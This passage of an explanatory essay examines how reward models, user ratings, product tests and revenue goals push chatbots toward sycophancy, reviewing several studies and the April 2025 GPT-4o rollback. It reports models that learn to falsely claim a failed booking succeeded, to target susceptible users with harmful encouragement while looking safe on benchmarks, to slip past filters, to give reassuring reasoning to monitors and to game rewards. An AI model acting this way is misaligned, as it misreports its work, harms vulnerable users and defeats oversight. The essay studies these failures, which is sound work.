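B can be negative even when reviewers prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. The agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to the tenth 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09 because the corrections have the higher average score. A few excellent corrections can therefore outweigh many mediocre ones. Heavy training gives the highest-scoring answers even more weight, so if a few agreeing answers score extremely well, a model that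 improves under light training can get worse under heavy training.

To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so human feedback often does teach accuracy.

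They then checked whether these scores predicted behaviour. Instead of training a model, they had one write several answers to each question and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing among more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This result is more convincing because they had measured the scores on a different model's answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

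The percentages cover only open-source reward models tested on questions with a planted mistake. Companies rarely publish their own reward models, which may do better or worse.

Reviewers may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the answers. They haven't tested this, but it matters for user feedback because a thumbs-up almost always comes from the person who asked. If the conjecture is right, users' ratings should favour agreement more than independent reviewers' ratings do.

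Balanced data wouldn't remove such a bias. Reviewers can favour whatever the user believes, so the reward model may learn to agree with both sides of the same dispute. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with a 20% starting rate, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the lead and keep the rate at 20%. They derived this mathematically but did not test it in training. The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer agrees only through what it leaves out.

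### Adding users' ratings to the reward

Developers usually want several qualities at once, so they may train on several reward signals. In simplified form, the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user rating

The developer chooses each weight w. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with real users in which Meta researchers used this kind of mixture. They set the weight on helpfulness to 0.7, the weight on safety to 0.3, and the weight on the user signal to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

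Those weights can be applied to two invented answers to someone who asks about a weak business plan, one honest and one flattering. The honest answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness. The flattering one scores 0.7 because paid reviewers notice that it skips the plan's main problem. Both score 1 for safety. The expected user ratings are 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

| Weight on user rating | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
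|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Nothing about the answers changes between the rows, and the helpfulness score still favours honesty in all of them. The order reverses once the weight on user ratings passes about 0.12. In general, the flattering answer wins when

w₃ > w₁ × (its shortfall in helpfulness) / (its lead in user rating)

If reviewers can't tell which answer is more helpful, they score both the same, and any positive weight on user ratings determines which answer gets the higher combined score. This is most likely when errors are hard to spot and reviewers are no better able than users to check the truth. A small weight can therefore have a large effect. A weight's effect also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every user score is equivalent to doubling the weight.

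The sum simplifies what Meta did. Han and colleagues applied each reward to its own set of messages, so the weights balanced the rewards across the whole training run rather than combining them into one score for each answer.

### Training on user ratings alone

Williams and colleagues, whose booking assistant learned to report success after a failed booking, tested the extreme case of training on user ratings alone. Their main experiments used thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users, with no separate score for helpfulness or safety. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and usually had a second copy of it play the users.

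The researchers trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. This suits chatbot feedback because users normally see only one answer. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used the updated model in the next round.

The researchers wrote about 128,000 opening situations, with the help of another language model, in four settings:

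| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on how to act on it |
| Booking | No mention of the failed booking | To claim success, discourage the trip or carry on as if it had not tried to book |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
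| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the risky-act conversations, and it already showed a high level of political agreement with users. Nobody had shown it how to manipulate anyone. Its answers varied at random, and the slightly more accommodating ones earned better ratings. Each round of training made such answers more common, and the next round began with the updated model. The researchers found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

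#### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Not everyone in a therapy-style chat would realistically reward encouragement to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Users whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful support, while those whose notes implied independence rewarded sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training rewards this behaviour because treating the two groups differently gets good ratings from both. The effect also appeared when the groups were distinguished by details other than notes describing users as gullible.

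Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not catch the behaviour. Even models trained on only susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. The benchmark questions lacked the personal details that set off the behaviour. A company that checked only average scores would see that the model was popular and find no sign of the problem.

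Paid reviewers offer some protection against this kind of targeting. A user's messages can reveal what that person likes to hear, but a model usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that reviewers share.

#### Remedies that partly failed

The researchers mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour. But it did improve the models' scores on the public benchmarks, which made them look safer than they were.

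As a second remedy, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried filters based on a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

Filtering can backfire. In booking conversations, the filter caught false claims of success, and the model stopped making them. Instead, it learned to question whether the customer should travel at all, which also avoided mentioning the error and was harder for the filter to detect. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the filter removed many bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

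Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before replying, it almost always described the harmful advice there as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Such notes are weak evidence of intent, because they may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer. But a monitor that relied on them would mostly find reassuring explanations.

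#### The objection that no real users took part

The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users rewarded. A critic could say the experiment shows only that training works, since the model gave the harmful answers it was rewarded for.

Williams and colleagues reply that real users need only behave this way occasionally, because the result with 2% shows that a small minority can be enough. They say real ratings might reward bad answers because people like validation, rate answers before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. They add that an experiment on real people would be expensive and, in settings such as drug use, possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

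The reply is most convincing for bookings, where even a sensible customer can't see the error. It is weakest for advice on risky acts, where simulated users rated the chatbot higher after a good experience with something harmful, a setup the researchers call unrealistic. The simulation can't show how quickly this would happen in a real product, because its users rated far more consistently than real ones do.

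### Hearts from real users

Han and colleagues had real user ratings, which Williams and colleagues lacked. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who enjoy a product may both give more hearts and come back more often.

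They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million messages.

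| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

At the higher weight, the model received about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain than it looks because Han and colleagues calculated its statistical significance as if each message were independent, although one person may send many messages.

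The growing number of goodbyes is a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. Training therefore taught the model to say goodbye, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

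The loss in helpfulness is harder to judge. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so the 16% fall that Han and colleagues report means little on its own. If the scores follow the pairwise formula, a gap of 0.25 implies that reviewers would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. They attribute the trade-off to a limited training budget, since training for hearts leaves less for helpfulness. The loss therefore doesn't show that users reward unhelpful answers. The hearts and helpfulness signals tended to agree.

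The researchers also found that the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone. It sometimes penalised justified refusals. Training on this signal alone would do almost nothing to make a model more accurate. The researchers reported no separate test of whether the trained versions made more factual errors or agreed more often with mistaken users, so the experiment doesn't establish that hearts made the chatbot sycophantic.

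Rewarding hearts clearly changed the model's manner. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These changes are milder than any in Williams and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because the other two rewards limited the effect, or because real users are harder to game than simulated ones.

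Han and colleagues suggest a stricter way to combine the signals, counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. In the invented business-plan example, if the minimum helpfulness score were 0.75, the flattering answer would get no credit for its hearts, and the honest one would win at every weight. The rule would still fail when the helpfulness score doesn't reflect an answer's errors.

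### What a warmer manner does to accuracy

A more cheerful chatbot would be harmless if its tone didn't change what it said. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether tone affects content in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They used no ratings, so they could study the effect of tone separately from the effect of user approval.

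The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer tone and compared a random 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples and doesn't require a reward model.

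The original and warm models answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of them, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on every task:

| Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
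| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise from the original models to the warm ones was 7.4 points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, 11 when it stated a false belief, and 12.1 when it contained both a false belief and an emotion. It was 5.2 points when the message expressed admiration for the model. The rise was thus largest for users who seemed to need comfort, as one would expect if the models had learned to put comfort ahead of correction.

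*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, includes the example of a user who believes that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model responded that he had died in Berlin. The warm model's response invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history and stated that declassified documents supported the claim.

The announcement also says that warm chatbots made 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, but the paper's summary gives 10 to 30 percentage points. That range is higher than the averages in the paper's main results, which run from about 5 to 12 points. The larger figures probably come from particular models and kinds of question. Relative to the original error rates, the average increase on plain questions was about 60 per cent.

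#### Ruling out other causes

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but warmth still raised the error rate by 7 points when the researchers adjusted for length.

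The most informative check trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). If the training process itself had caused the errors, these models should have got worse too. They did about as well as the original models or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported this check for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. Across the three, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. For example, cold replies are more direct, and directness may itself help a model correct people.

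Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any training, also reduced accuracy, though by less and not in every case. A company could therefore unintentionally make its model less accurate with a few lines of instructions.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer makes it less accurate. Large developers use more elaborate training than the study did, and could reward warmth and accuracy together. The tests may also overstate the everyday risk if people rarely combine a factual question with a personal disclosure and a false belief. On the other hand, the study trained models on ordinary conversations, and a company building a companion app might use much more emotional material.

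#### Where the link between warmth and error comes from

The researchers offer two possible explanations. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on human text may associate warmth with giving way. Or reviewers may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. All five models had been trained to follow instructions before the experiment, so either explanation could apply.

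Repeating the warmth training on models that had never learned from human preferences would help show how much of the link between warmth and errors comes from human writing and how much from earlier ratings. If these models' error rates rose just as much, the link would come mainly from human writing, and better ratings alone wouldn't remove it. If they rose less, earlier ratings would be part of the cause.

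Training on users' heart reactions made the replies of Meta's chatbot warmer. Warmth made five other models less accurate, but those models learned from rewritten replies, while Meta's learned from a mixture of rewards that included helpfulness. The missing test is to run Ibrahim and colleagues' questions on the three versions of Meta's chatbot that Han and colleagues trained, which would show whether the hearts also reduced accuracy.

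## How product tests and revenue goals decide what is released

Training often produces several candidate models, such as the three versions of Meta's chatbot, and the company must choose which one to release. If it picks the one its test users like best, it may release a more agreeable model even if it never trains on ratings.

### From candidate models to a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose new versions of the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025. Engineers tried many small changes separately and combined the promising ones into a single candidate. They tested the candidate offline, without users, on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Staff who knew the company's rules for its models then talked to it at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

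OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, though mostly to track its progress. It then gave models that passed to a small number of users in an A/B test. Analysts compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

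*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in *The New York Times*, describes how OpenAI used these checks to narrow the candidates for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions and A/B tested only the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Because these finalists were all capable by the company's own measures, users' reactions played a large part in the choice between them.

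Choosing among finalists this way can favour flattery even if nobody intends it. Suppose five equally accurate candidates differ by chance in how flattering they are, and the correlation between flattery and the share of users who return is 0.3. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the highest return rate will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.16) more flattering than the typical candidate. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had started from the previous winner and the spread had stayed the same, flattery would have increased by about 1.7 standard deviations in total. In practice, candidates also differ in accuracy and staff can correct an increase in flattery if they notice it, so this calculation shows only how a weak preference could accumulate.

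### What a test of a few days can detect

The size of an A/B test limits what analysts can find in it. If p is the share of users who do something, such as return the next day, and each group has n users, the smallest change they can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With a factor of 2.8, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to a common behaviour and a rare problem. The 0.07% rate is OpenAI's later estimate of the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

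| Users in each group | Detectable change in a 50% return rate | Detectable rise in a problem affecting 0.07% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | To about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | To about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | To about 0.08% |

With 10,000 users in each group, the rare problem would have to more than double before analysts could be confident that it had increased. They would also have to look for it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

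Harm to users can raise the average that a product test measures. If 2% of users become so dependent on a chatbot that their chance of returning the next day rises from 50% to 80%, the overall return rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. In a test with 100,000 users per group, that is about the smallest gain analysts could reliably detect, and they would have no reason to suspect that it came from harm.

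Short tests can miss effects that take time to appear. Users may enjoy praise at first but find it irritating a month later, and most people who pay monthly will not come up for renewal during a week-long test. Test users are also scattered among people who have the old version, so they seldom see one another's conversations. After a full release, users can post the silliest replies and compare them. A short test could still catch flattery if reviewers read a sample of conversations from each group and checked whether the praise was deserved.

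### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company published two explanations within about a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

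OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, described the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

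Changes that seem safe separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.04 to the flattering answer's score. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.06. With all three, it trails by 0.02, and training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published how it weights its reward signals.

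Before launch, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rules for its models discouraged the behaviour and some of its researchers were studying related problems. Managers had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and they launched because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later described that decision as "the wrong call".

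By Sunday the company could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

The episode is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass ordinary product tests, because OpenAI admitted it against its own interest. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Retraining the same model without the thumbs signal would show how much the signal contributed, but neither account includes this comparison.

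### What employees told The New York Times

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs. They based their claims on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, by name |
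| Test users preferred the April version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off | An unnamed team member; OpenAI confirms that some testers thought so |
| That team created a discussion channel about the sycophancy problem | Three unnamed employees |
| Updates before HH had also made ChatGPT too sycophantic | A public post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
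| Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025 | Four unnamed employees with access to the company's messages |
| One goal was 5% more daily active users by the end of 2025 | An internal memo that the article describes but does not reproduce |

OpenAI said that test users liked the model, but it didn't mention that they came back more often, as the four unnamed employees claim. If they are right, HH raised the return rate, which the product team had come to treat as an important measure of success. OpenAI hasn't published the return rates, so outsiders can't check how large the rise was or how long it lasted.

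OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with three employees' account that the team responsible for tone had set up a channel to discuss it. The accounts could both be true if the team discussed it outside the formal review. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

The rollback didn't remove the problem completely. OpenAI restored a March version, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was among those Altman called too sycophantic. The company didn't go back to an older model because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's first account said the restored version had "more balanced behavior", which was probably true compared with HH.

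The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some people came back every day for hours while their condition worsened, so a rising return rate can include users who are becoming more ill. The cases don't show how common such crises are, or whether these people would have become ill without the chatbot.

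Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the finding doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. But a company that measures satisfaction only by visits would class these people among its most satisfied users.

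OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company paid attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable interpretation for many people, who wouldn't keep using a tool that failed them. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, was less validating and handled signs of mental illness better.

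Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. According to the four employees, Turley wrote in an October message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company was under the strongest competitive pressure it had ever faced. Staff could meet a goal of 5% more daily users through better answers or new features instead of flattery, but the goal makes a safer, less popular model harder to defend.

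### What a subscription pays for

A subscriber's value to a company depends on how long the person keeps paying. If a fixed share of subscribers cancels each month, the average total payment is

monthly price / monthly cancellation rate

ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheaper plan, cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States in January 2026. If, hypothetically, 5% of subscribers cancelled each month, the average subscriber would pay $160 in total. If 6% cancelled, that total would fall by 17%, to $133. This is why a company would care about a small change in how many people leave.

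That gives the company a reason to avoid answers that customers eventually regret, if it can connect the regret to the answers. A monthly cancellation rate of 5% works out to about 1.2% over a seven-day test, and a rate of 6% to about 1.4%. By the earlier formula, a test with 10,000 subscribers in each group could not reliably detect this difference. Ratings and return visits give a clearer result sooner, so managers may rely on them even when they care more about cancellations.

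OpenAI has moved its business goals closer to this longer view. In a December 2026 memo to staff that CNBC saw, its president, Greg Brockman, made revenue the company's most important business measure. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions*, the guiding figure is now "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly active users. Such a figure adds up expected future income, counting it for less the later it arrives. A user who visits daily for a month and then leaves adds less to it than one who stays for years.

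The change could favour accuracy, because Brockman wants to build capabilities that people and businesses will pay for, but it could also favour flattery if that keeps subscribers paying. Revenue forecasts are based on what people do now, so return visits may still be used to predict who will stay. OpenAI also still has an interest in free users, who make up the vast majority of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users and now see advertisements.

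### What advertisements add to the incentive

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to test advertisements. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would label them and keep them separate from the answers. It planned to place ads below relevant answers, but not near subjects such as health or politics, and not to show them to users it believed were under 18. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages.

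OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* notes that ads appear only on the free and Go plans.

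Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Mint puts the company's total revenue at the end of September at $50 billion a year, so advertising supplied about 2%. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* cites estimates that only 43.4% of eligible American users saw any ads, and questions whether the ads bring advertisers enough sales. Advertising can therefore explain little of how ChatGPT has behaved so far, and nothing about the April 2025 update, which came before the ads. Its influence could increase as the advertising business grows.

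Most ChatGPT campaigns either pay for each click or aim for a result such as a sale. For those that pay by the click, income is roughly

conversations × share with an advertisement × clicks per advertisement × price per click

This formula doesn't include the accuracy of the answers, which matters only if it changes how often people return or what they click on. A pleasing answer that leads to another conversation can therefore earn as much as a correct one.

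Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes the case against advertising in its assistant, Claude. If a user says they can't sleep, an assistant without advertisements would explore the likely causes, while one with them would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people in conversation and bringing them back, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects these incentives to grow once revenue targets depend on advertising.

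OpenAI's principles address part of this argument by stating, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But daily active users are a different measure, so a company could keep this promise and still set a goal for daily users, as OpenAI reportedly had three months earlier. The promise that advertisements won't influence answers prohibits favouring advertisers, but a model could flatter everyone equally without breaking it.

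In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that early results showed no effect on its measures of consumer trust, which it didn't define, and that users rarely dismissed the ads. In AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Benji Shomair, who runs monetization at OpenAI, ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers third. He also says OpenAI has refused some partners' requests.

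Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its position. It earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gains when subscribers return, even without advertisers. It mocked chatbot advertisements in commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl. AdExchanger cites estimates that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies may reasonably decide differently.

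### When users of companion apps say goodbye

Companion apps sell an ongoing relationship with a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most of them benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

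The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in short conversations on six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

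| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one that sold no premium extras at the time. The contrast fits the idea that revenue goals encourage manipulation, but one app isn't enough to establish it. Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences. The audit also can't show whether developers wrote these replies into their products, trained models on engagement, or let the models imitate clingy characters from fiction.

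To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot either said goodbye politely or used one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a brief exchange that ended with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

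| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary farewell did. The largest increase was 14 times according to the paper's summary, but nearly 16 times based on the average number of messages. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and many stayed out of politeness. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In 75.4% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

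Engagement rose even though people weren't enjoying themselves, so usage can be a poor measure of whether a chatbot pleases its users, let alone whether it tells them the truth.

In the second experiment, pleas and pretended restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. But hinting that the app had one more thing to say kept people longest and carried no measurable penalty, even though they recognised it as manipulative. A company that monitored both engagement and cancellations would still have a reason to use it. However, participants only imagined using the app, and someone who heard the same hint every evening might lose patience.

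### Training models to win customers

Companies also use language models to write sales pitches and advertisements, where success means a customer chooses their product. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models directly for this kind of success. In three simulated contests, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

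For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a text, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose between them while playing 20 different people. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of these simulated people preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the reasons they gave. The researchers then had simulated audiences compare each trained model's writing with the original model's. They had told the models to stay truthful, and used GPT-4o to look for false claims.

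The win rates below are percentage points above the 50% that two equally good models would get.

| Contest and model | Training | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Imitation | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | Imitation | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
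| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After text-feedback training, the model described it as soft, flexible silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Customers could reward the pitch, but they had no way to find out that the claim was false and return the case.

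The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7% in relative terms. The other raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The summary's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

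The percentages also make the sales results look more certain than they are. If each rate is based on one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Llama's false pitches rose from about 23 to 27 and Qwen's from about 9 to 15. Differences this small could be due to chance. By the same calculation, Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

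Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. El and Zou checked two models for five kinds of harmful content and found an increase in the other nine of the ten cases. So winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. Whether it does may depend on the errors a model makes at the start, although El and Zou didn't test that explanation.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so they partly shared the simulated customers' preferences. This supports the gain in sales, but it doesn't show that people chose those pitches because of false claims.

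### Whether flattery drives paying customers away

People who pay for correct work have a reason to reject a flattering model. A programmer whose code fails loses hours, and a business that acts on a bad forecast loses money, so these customers may move to a competitor. If they provide most of a company's revenue, its commercial interest should favour accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic are both competing for business customers.

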